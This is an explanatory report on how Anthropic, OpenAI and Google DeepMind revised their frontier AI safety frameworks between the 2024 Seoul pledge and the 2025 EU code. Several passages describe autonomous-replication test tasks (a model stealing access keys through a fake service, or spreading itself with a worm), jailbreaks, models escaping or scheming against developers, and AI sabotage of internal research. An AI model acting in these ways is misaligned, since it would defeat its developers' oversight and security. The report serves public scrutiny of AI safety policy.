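# How AI companies revised their frontier safety frameworks between the Seoul pledge of May 2024 and the EU code of July 2025

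## What safety frameworks are and what the companies had promised by May 2024

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its most advanced ("frontier") models for, and what it will do if a model has them. These abilities could lead to deaths or damage on a very large scale; the standard example is helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a large part in inventing these frameworks.

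The early frameworks were voluntary, and each company wrote its own and could rewrite it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. In July 2025, a European Union code of practice specified part of what a framework should contain. Between those dates, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all revised their frameworks, and people who follow the field closely disagreed about whether the new versions were stricter or laxer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision divided AI safety and security experts, several of whom publicly commended the company for it.

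### A promise with a condition attached

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before it releases the model or trains it further. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls this an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The general design goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published when it was called ARC Evals.

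METR argued that people who disagree about the danger could all accept the conditional form. Those who expect dangerous abilities soon would get a halt when tests found them, while those who think the worry is premature would have to accept little more than the testing itself, as long as it kept finding nothing. METR added that this works only if the tests are accurate.

In Karnofsky's example, the risk is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The company turns that risk into a capability threshold, a described level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The threshold might be the ability to give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, enough guidance to have a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

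Nobody can run that experiment, so the company begins with a test that is easier to run, such as a set of chemistry and biology questions. If the model does worse than a person working without a leading AI model, the company can reasonably argue that the threshold is a long way off and release the model with ordinary precautions. If the next model does well on the questions, the company might recruit volunteers to attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous agent, and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Even if the model helped, this would not prove that it had crossed the threshold, since the tests are easier than the real task, but a cautious company would act anyway to leave itself a buffer. Testers also have to work to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because a model that fails when they prompt it carelessly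 may succeed once someone gives it better tools or trains it a little more.

Once the tests indicate that a model could be dangerous, the company needs two kinds of safeguard. It may release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it, which might mean training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, and paying experts to try to break both protections. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) securely enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. In METR's version of the example, a company that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model at all, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and develop no further models with such abilities until its security is good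 enough. Publishing the weights of such a model would defeat both safeguards, at least with current technology.

METR and Karnofsky both accepted that a careful company might need an exception to its commitments if reckless rivals pressed ahead. METR said the company should first exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It should also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the exception and that its own work is no longer safe. Competitor clauses, which let a company change its safeguards because of what another developer does, have since become one of the most disputed parts of the frameworks.

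Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would be enough. Karnofsky described the first frameworks as prototypes for later regulation and warned that many of their tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two. On that view, a company can rewrite its framework without breaking its promise, depending on what it changes.

### The three frameworks in force at the Seoul summit

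Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), came first and took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models grow more dangerous. Anthropic loosely modelled them on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply once a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed a low level of autonomous ability. Each level has one set of measures for holding the model's weights and another for using or releasing the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model, an approach it described as "building the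 airplane while flying it". When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) also compared it to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before bringing a product to market.

The beta Preparedness Framework of 18 December (OpenAI, 2023) named four Tracked Categories, the risk areas in which OpenAI would measure its models: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each category, OpenAI would grade a model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. The grade without safeguards determined how tightly the company had to guard the model. OpenAI could release a model to users only if its grade with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Safeguards could therefore bring a dangerous model back within the limits, and OpenAI noted that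 they might include restricting access to trusted parties.

On 17 May, four days before the summit, Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. The first version had seven, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It also set out five levels of security for model weights and four levels of deployment safeguards, but did not yet match them to the CCLs. Instead, the company would draw up a response plan when a model passed an early warning test. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had both specified which safeguards went with which thresholds, whereas Google DeepMind would decide case by case and left the matching to a later version. In *Introducing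 the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) gave early 2025 as the target for putting the whole framework into practice.

By the Seoul summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to specific consequences, while Google DeepMind had mostly described a method. All three companies told readers to expect changes.

### What the companies signed in Seoul, and what came after

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen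 them, and describe its safeguards and what it would do when a model reached a threshold. The thresholds could be based on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company could apparently satisfy that clause by reporting that none do.

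Under the pledge, signatories' approaches to the agreed outcomes "may evolve", but a company that changed its approach had to explain the change and its reasons publicly. Read literally, this allows a company to raise a threshold or drop a safeguard and still keep the pledge, as long as it explains itself and still has thresholds, safeguards and a procedure for stopping. The text contains no penalties. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

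The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or EU code, came closest to being such a measure in this period. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a guide to how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Companies choose whether to sign. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and includes rules on frameworks, such as a requirement that signatories define measurable tiers of risk.

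Anthropic revised its framework most often. Its policy page lists eight versions, three of them from the fourteen months between Seoul and the EU code (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind published its second framework on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. OpenAI announced its revision in April, after the summit, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), though it had already published a beta framework in 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate document to show how its practices line up with the EU code and Californian law. That August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Preparedness Framework would change again.

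| Date | Company or body | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | FSF 1.0 |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Seoul commitments |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
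| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 |
| July 2025 | European Union | EU code |
| By December 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 (versions 3.1 to 3.3 followed by 26 May) |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, alongside the Preparedness Framework |

### Seven questions to ask of a revision

A company can tighten one clause and loosen another in the same revision, so judging the revision as a whole requires looking at its parts first. METR sorts the contents of frameworks into nine elements, from capability thresholds to rules for updating the framework. Seven questions cover most of the comparison between an old version and a new one.

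1. Which risks does the framework cover? If a company stops testing for a risk, it has loosened its framework, though another of its policies may take the risk over.
2. How high does each threshold sit? A higher threshold lets more capable models through before the company has to do anything. The point of comparison matters as well. Many thresholds concern marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to the danger that already exists, and a company that counts its rivals' models as part of the existing danger will find that its own adds less. Anthropic's first policy ruled that comparison out.
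3. What response does the threshold trigger? It may be a named safeguard, or a plan that the company will write when the time comes. It may hold up only the release of a model, or its training too.
4. When and how does the company test? The first frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic promised a test after every fourfold increase and OpenAI after any increase of more than twofold. Google DeepMind aimed at every sixfold increase, which by Google DeepMind's rough estimate corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.
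5. Who outside the company checks? An auditor who can repeat the tests is worth more than one who reads a summary.
6. What exceptions exist? Competitor clauses belong here, and so do emergency provisions. Anthropic's first policy had one for the case of, say, a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.
7. Who may change the text? At Anthropic the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. At OpenAI the leadership decided and the board could overrule it. Google DeepMind promised periodic reviews without naming anyone who had to approve the outcome.

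The wording of the answers also matters. A company that doesn't test has broken its word if it wrote "we will test" in its framework, but not if it wrote "we are aiming to test."

The answers can also conflict within a single clause. Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months, as well as after each fourfold increase in compute. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late and that the definition of the interval had been ambiguous. The new policy clarified the definition and lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. Outsiders could hold the company to the new rule more easily, but it called for testing half as often. Whether they were better off depends on how much the extra time improved the testing, which readers cannot tell from the policy's wording.

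A company's old promises don't always describe what it did. Anthropic had meant to design its tests so that a model would trigger them well before it became dangerous, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. A year later it acknowledged that in one domain it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish that margin, because existing methods could not predict it with confidence. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Deleting a promise that a company was not keeping may not change its practice, but it removes a specific number that critics could cite. Vaguer promises give critics nothing that specific. OpenAI's beta framework provided for audits by independent third parties, at intervals set by an internal advisory group or whenever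 the company's leadership or board asked for one. Because the text gave no dates, outsiders could not tell when an audit was overdue.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the April 2025 version "clearly better" than the beta and found it more sensibly organised. But the reviewer didn't consider it much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify what level of assurance the safeguards had to reach.

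Of the seven answers, those on exceptions and the power to amend deserve extra weight, because either can undo everything else in the document, even though they usually take up only a few lines. A strict threshold that lapses as soon as a competitor releases a similar model may restrain a company less than a lenient one that the company cannot set aside.

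## Anthropic's revisions from October 2024 to May 2025

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between the Seoul summit and the EU code. It rewrote almost every clause in version 2.0 (October 2024), then made a few changes in each of versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025). All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 during most of these months, so the changes mainly concerned safeguards that the company did not yet need. It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect.

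### How a test could stop training under version 1.0

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever a model triggered the ASL-3 tests before the matching security measures were ready. Its most detailed test was for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and keep running without human help. Anthropic published sample tasks and a pass mark for this test.

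The five sample tasks would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm to spread a language model agent across poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of about $1,000 per try. It reached the warning threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to replace them.

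Anthropic wanted its sixfold buffer between alarm and danger because a model becomes more capable between tests. It tested again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that narrowly avoided setting off the alarm would have, by the next test, at most two thirds of the effective compute at which the danger began. Training could continue during testing.

Under its first policy, Anthropic could decide that an alarm was false, but before continuing it had to write new tests and amend the policy, and only the board could approve an amendment. Executives therefore could not overrule a failed test by themselves, which made this part of the policy stricter than it first appears.

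### From test scores to a written argument

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) separated thresholds from safeguards. "ASL-3" had previously referred to a set of measures and, more loosely, to the models that needed them. Now it refers only to the measures, and each capability threshold has its own list of required safeguards. A model that can help novices build weapons needs all the ASL-3 safeguards, while one that can automate AI research needs at least the ASL-3 security safeguards. This change alone neither loosens nor tightens the policy, but it makes it easier to see which safeguards each danger requires.

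Anthropic also gave up fixed tests. Its staff must now argue in a Capability Report that a model is far enough below each threshold. They have to map the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, run tests that give strong evidence that it lacks the necessary skills, and show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of it. They also have to estimate how much results will improve before the next round of testing. In a second document, the Safeguards Report, they must argue that the ASL-3 measures work. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) credits the idea to safety cases, the structured arguments that operators in other high-risk industries make before they run a dangerous system.

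Under version 2.0, a model stays at ASL-2 only if Anthropic can show that it belongs there. Otherwise, the company must treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. Previously, version 1.0 kept a model at ASL-2 unless it failed a test. Anthropic said it made the change because tests written in advance may miss new risks or be triggered too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each set.

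The new standard is more demanding as written, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has met it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the report before deployment, but the policy doesn't give them a vote. So the board lost the one operational decision that version 1.0 had in effect given it, whether training could resume after a false alarm.

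In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares the safety practices of AI companies, thought it acceptable that Anthropic had replaced specific measures with a promise to argue its case, since nobody can work out the right measures far in advance. But safety would then depend on the procedure for judging that case, which he thought amounted to little more than two executives deciding. He judges such policies by what he calls the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks. The test is whether a policy would still be enough if a company that did not share Anthropic's worries adopted it. He thought version 2.0 failed this test.

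A commenter on the post asked why the decision did not belong to the board or the trust, which are more independent, and guessed that Anthropic thought the trust would be too slow or know too little. The commenter also wanted the Responsible Scaling Officer to have a fixed term that nobody could cut short. Version 2.0 has no such protection, although staff can report the officer's conduct to board members.

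### A higher threshold for autonomy, and none for cyberattacks

Version 2.0 loosened the policy most clearly on autonomous replication. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the replication tasks would have required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic must then test further, publish an update on its progress and specify more of its safeguards, but it need not have ASL-3 security in place. It wrote that it would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" that standard by then.

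Anthropic explained that it had set the old threshold as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. That may well be right, since the first policy itself described an ASL-3 model as unlikely to survive on its own in the real world. But Anthropic had promised safeguards at a described level of ability, and it reduced that commitment as models approached that level.

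Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with one for AI research, which a model could cross in two ways. It could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, or it could cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from more computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training run. A model would cross the threshold in the second way if it caused two years of such growth to happen in one, a roughly thousandfold increase (35 times 35).

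Stein-Perlman had several doubts about the thousandfold threshold. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so the company has to infer it from noisy benchmark scores. If it waits until it has seen a thousandfold increase in a year, progress by then will be even faster. Also, if the supply of computation keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires the other sources of progress to more than double theirs. Algorithms and later improvements together contributed a factor of 8.4 a year (2.8 times 3). To reach 35 squared, or about 1,200, in a year while computation still contributes only 4.2, they would have to contribute about 290. That is 2.7 years of progress at the old pace, so AI would have to make this part of research 2.7 times as fast before the model crossed the threshold.

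Version 2.0 set a threshold for automated AI research, a danger that the first policy had only sketched. In 2023, in its early thoughts on ASL-4, Anthropic had listed models that would be a massive boost to a malicious AI developer. The new threshold required at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to need more, including protection against theft by states. The policy now had a rule for automated AI research and a weaker one for replication.

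Anthropic made its wording on weapons more precise in version 2.0. The first policy referred to a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Under version 2.0, Anthropic asks whether a model significantly helps people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to use them. It compares this with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. By fixing the baseline at 2023, Anthropic kept its earlier rule against counting other companies' models as part of the background risk.

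The safeguard requirements are worded less carefully. To meet the ASL-3 standard for releasing a model, Anthropic must show that attackers are highly unlikely to get help from it that greatly increases their abilities "relative to other available tools". Read literally, those tools could include a rival's model. On that reading, Anthropic could meet the standard with weaker safeguards once a competitor had released a similar model, without invoking any exception.

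Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy moved cyber operations to a list of capabilities under investigation, with no threshold or required safeguards. Testing for these capabilities may take place before or after release. Version 1.0 had named cyber risks, together with weapons, as a field in which Anthropic would look for ASL-3 abilities, and had required experts to test for them before Anthropic released an ASL-3 model. The change narrows the policy's coverage, although version 1.0 never set a cyber threshold that outsiders could have checked.

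### Testing that may start late, without a fixed margin

The wording of the change from three months to six left a gap. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model needed a full assessment, and to carry one out if effective compute had risen fourfold or six months' worth of other improvements had accumulated. The full assessment should "ideally" finish about a month later.

Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for now but wanted a plain promise to assess models at least that often. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already contained one. Stein-Perlman answered that if "routinely" meant every two months, the company might check after five and a half months, find that nothing was due, and not check again until seven and a half. Another commenter pointed out that the new clause governs when an assessment starts, while the old one had implied a date by which it had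 to finish. Nobody in the exchange thought that Anthropic intended to test late, but it bothered Stein-Perlman that he could no longer write that the company had clearly committed to a six-month interval.

Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold buffer and the rule that testers should allow for improvements costing up to 1 percent of the training budget. Testers must instead match the effort of realistic attackers and make informal forecasts. If Anthropic was right that nobody could yet predict the margin, the sixfold figure was too precise. But it also tied the size of the margin to the frequency of testing, and version 2.0 has no equivalent. The officer may limit further training if a model is just below a threshold, but doesn't have to.

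### Looser instructions for safeguards

Anthropic also replaced many of the specific measures in ASL-3 with general standards. In the table below, red-teaming means having experts attack the system to find its weaknesses, and a jailbreak is a way to get around a model's refusals.

| Matter | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming before release | World-class experts try for at least many dozens of hours per topic and fail | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently; no hours or pass mark |
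| Internal use | Same set of deployment measures, with monitored logs | Access controls and monitoring |
| Records of use | Kept for at least 30 days | Kept where "necessary" |
| New jailbreaks | Fixed promptly, for example in half the time a catastrophe would take | Fixed before they meaningfully help an attacker |
| Theft by states | Not possible without significant expense | Out of scope if the state targets Anthropic specifically |
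| Theft by staff | Sensitive steps need more than one person | Controls against most insider risk |
| Checks on security | A dedicated in-house team of attackers | Plans for audits, with independent validation and outside attackers |

Anthropic described the change as a move towards outcomes, which would let it adapt as it learned more, but the revision also narrowed the protection against attacks by states. Version 1.0 was supposed to make theft expensive even for a government. Among state attackers, version 2.0 covers only programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The changelog lists this as a clarification of which attackers are in scope, but it excludes hostile states whose intelligence services target Anthropic specifically, which version 1.0 had partly covered. Anthropic argued that further tests should confirm that an ASL-3 model would add little to what such states can already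 do.

Version 2.0 immediately lowered one standard for models Anthropic was already selling, though nearly everything else in it concerned future models. Anthropic removed the ASL-2 protection against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers, on the grounds that models at ASL-2 had not reached dangerous thresholds.

Version 2.0 replaced the term "containment" with "security". In the first policy, Anthropic had used "containment" to cover both theft of a model and a model escaping by itself during internal use. The security standards of version 2.0 deal with theft and unauthorised access. Stein-Perlman noticed that, apart from a parenthesis about replication, the new policy did not mention models that copy themselves out or scheme against their developers. He added that the old policy had not really addressed escape at ASL-3 either, so the immediate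 loss was small. Version 2.0 does mention misalignment, where models pursue goals their developers did not intend, in another context. Anthropic expected to require a strong argument about that risk for a model that reaches the AI research threshold.

Version 2.0 tightened some rules on pausing and loosened others. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't ready, the chief executive and the officer can approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model or, where the problem is security, delete its weights. Version 1.0 had only required executives to consider deletion. Anthropic also kept the rule that it will not train an equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security is in place. But it dropped an undertaking to manage its plans and finances so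 that it could afford a pause, and a company that hasn't prepared for the cost may find it harder to stop when its policy requires it.

In October 2024 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. A detailed reply in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post partly agreed, saying that the autonomy threshold was much higher and the deployment standard somewhat weaker. It said the weapons threshold was mostly no weaker, though it might leave out moderately sophisticated non-state groups. It also said the security standard was no weaker, which is hard to reconcile with the old policy's wording on state attackers. The reply agreed that the new policy was vaguer but noted that the first version was less precise than SaferAI implied.

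Stein-Perlman at first found the security standard too vague, and closer to a list of themes than to a commitment. Another commenter objected that version 2.0 was more specific where it mattered most, because it named the groups of attackers to defend against and described how the company would validate its defences. Stein-Perlman then changed his mind and concluded that general commitments were better, because a company that tied itself to particular measures before anyone knew which worked best would waste effort on the wrong ones. He added that strong versions of general commitments would need outside auditors to check the company's judgement.

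### Four lapses and the case for flexibility

Anthropic published a list of its own failures with version 2.0. It had finished its tests three days late, left out basic elicitation techniques and not designed one set of tests around the sixfold buffer. It had also replaced the five sample tasks for autonomy without amending the policy. It said that the policy was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment, and that the new tasks were better. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to keep better track of its own compliance.

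The lapses only partly support the first lesson. The late tests are some evidence that three months was too short, since the teams used the extra days to improve their work. The missing buffer is better evidence, because no one knew how to produce the margin that the policy called for. The other two lapses don't support the lesson. Under version 1.0, testers were already supposed to use close to the best elicitation techniques available, so when they left out something as ordinary as step-by-step reasoning, they failed to follow a sensible rule. The last lapse came from ambiguous text, and the remedy for that is clearer text, which may be stricter or looser.

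Anthropic maintained that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Stein-Perlman did not believe this and quoted the company's own report on Claude 3, whose testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities. An Anthropic employee then clarified that the testers had missed a good deal, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them. Stein-Perlman had already accepted that much. The two sides therefore agreed that the models had been safe to release but disagreed about how well Anthropic had described its testing. The gap between models' abilities and the thresholds shrinks as models improve, so the same lapse would matter more a few generations later.

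In the argument over the replaced tasks, Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of treating a binding threshold as a mere early warning, but he withdrew the charge and apologised after another reader went through the wording. The policy had defined the threshold by a type of task, and the five tasks were only examples. However, the same reader found that five tasks were too few to make a reliable alarm. If a model can do exactly half of all tasks of this kind, and its results on them are independent, it has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five and so not setting off the alarm. Counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries would partly offset this.

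### Outside checks and the power to amend

Version 2.0 is stricter than version 1.0 on outside scrutiny. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports when it deploys a model, to tell a US government body if a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2, and to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it had followed its own procedures. It also gave staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously, which version 1.0 had put off until ASL-3, and promised that contracts would not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The yearly review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive had received a Capability Report without checking whether its conclusion was right.

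In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, an Anthropic employee defended this limit, writing that no outside body could currently carry out a full audit and that METR itself had said its past work did not amount to one. Stein-Perlman answered that METR had lacked the access it needed and had worked under confidentiality agreements, both of which Anthropic could change. Someone from METR then wrote that it was short of staff and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice. But companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger constraint, the person added, and it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that nobody could do anything useful. METR could, for example, review a company's test plans or place an employee inside the company to watch the process, which would take much less work than a full evaluation. Anthropic was right that a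 complete audit was not available in 2024, but that doesn't explain why it left out these less demanding kinds of checking.

The rule for amending the policy hardly changed, and the board must still approve any amendment. Version 2.0 adds that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and that Anthropic will record them in a changelog. It also lets either of them decide what an unintentionally ambiguous clause means. A footnote on competitors replaced the old emergency exception about a rogue state.

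Anthropic could therefore rewrite its commitments whenever its board agreed. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 rewrite, an employee acknowledged that readers had easily formed the impression that the commitments were a way of "binding ourselves to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not change his mind.

### Version 2.1 and the promise to define ASL-4

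On 31 March 2025 Anthropic added a second weapons threshold and split the one for AI research. In version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the existing weapons threshold became CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The new one, CBRN-4, concerns models that substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme that has its own experts, for instance by designing new weapons. Under Anthropic's working definition, which covers only biology, a model reaches CBRN-4 if it enables a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to matching a world-class state bioweapons programme.

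This extended the policy to a danger for which it previously had no threshold, but left a gap between the two definitions. Neither plainly covers a model that would give modest but real help to a small group of trained scientists without state backing, while being of little use to novices and falling well short of CBRN-4.

Version 2.1 split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, dramatically accelerating AI development. In version 2.0, Anthropic had set ASL-3 security as the minimum for both but expected that either would require security against states. Version 2.1 raises the minimum for AI R&D-5 to ASL-4. For AI R&D-4, it requires ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has found and reduced the most pressing risks from misaligned models, and it drops the expectation of stronger security. Anthropic presented these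 changes as clarification, which is a fair description of the change to AI R&D-5.

Version 2.1 also dropped the 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, by which Anthropic meant before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. The promise appears in two forms. In the broader one, the company would define ASL-4, including its safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. In the narrower and more detailed one, it would describe the ASL-4 capabilities and the tests that would warn of them. Both were meant to ensure that Anthropic knew what the next danger looked like before it built a model one level below it.

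Anthropic dropped the promise in two stages. In version 2.0, it wrote that it was working on the thresholds for ASL-4 and would add them to the policy. Before deploying a model that needed ASL-3, it would test the model against these "forthcoming" thresholds. This moved the deadline from training to deployment. The changelog, which describes the most notable changes, does not mention this one, although a commenter under Stein-Perlman's post noticed that the old requirement seemed to be gone. Anthropic had pledged at Seoul to explain publicly any change in its approach, but it did not explain this one for five and a half months.

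With version 2.1, Anthropic explained that it had "decided not to maintain" its commitment to define tests for each level before developing models at the level below. It argued that thresholds do not come in neat groups, so the rule would add complexity for no benefit. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards, and describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

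Whether Anthropic kept its original promise depends on which form of the promise one uses. Seven weeks before it activated ASL-3, it had published descriptions of the capabilities that would require ASL-4, which was the core of the narrower promise. It had not published specific warning tests for those capabilities, which that promise also required. It had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards either, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 both leave the details for CBRN-4 to a future update. The broader promise was still unfulfilled when Claude Opus 4 came out. The policies don't show when that model's training passed the point at which the old deadline would have applied.

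The replacement gives less warning, because Anthropic no longer has to define a danger while it is still a full level away and can leave the safeguards undefined until just before it trains a model that needs them. The argument about neat groups is reasonable, since a model might be strong in biology and weak in research, but Anthropic could have addressed it by promising to define the next threshold in each field separately.

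### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last revision before ASL-3 came into force, took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote about the ASL-3 security standard. The standard lists Anthropic's own employees among the people who might try to steal a model's weights, and the footnote specifies which of them the company does not commit to stopping.

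| | Footnote in versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Footnote in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will do | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Who is out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Further work | Part of the preparations for ASL-4 | Part of the preparations for "higher security levels" |

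Anthropic changed a few words in a footnote and excluded many more people from the standard's scope. The old footnote excluded insiders only if they were both state-backed and highly sophisticated, whereas either is enough under the new one. The new footnote also defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with routine access who copies the weights for money or out of a grudge therefore falls outside the standard, even without special skill or a foreign government's involvement. The standard still covers staff who neither have such access nor can request it, though they would already find it hardest to steal the weights.

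Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without its protections, and a jailbreak that works on every kind of question is more likely to cause that than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they do not change the level of risk much. At AI R&D-4, the main threat is that AI systems will sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

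The first argument is the weakest. A thief can publish stolen weights, giving large numbers of people the model without its protections, and Anthropic cannot recall a published model the way it can fix a jailbreak. Limiting access to a small number of employees makes theft less likely but does not reduce the damage a single thief can do. In 2023 Anthropic itself gave weaponised misuse of a stolen model as the main reason for securing ASL-3 models. The argument about AI R&D-4 is sounder, but it suggests that ASL-3 security does little against the main threat there and that Anthropic has to rely mostly on its written case on misalignment.

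Anthropic may well restrict these employees' access despite the footnote. In October 2024, in plans it described as non-binding, it said it would remove standing high-level access to the weights and require a colleague's approval for temporary access. Under version 2.2, however, the company can meet the ASL-3 standard even if those controls would not stop a determined employee.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, a change it called "a minor revision" on its policy page. Eight days after the change, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and had to meet the standard for the first time. It had not established that the model had reached CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule this out, and its policy required it to act as though the model had.

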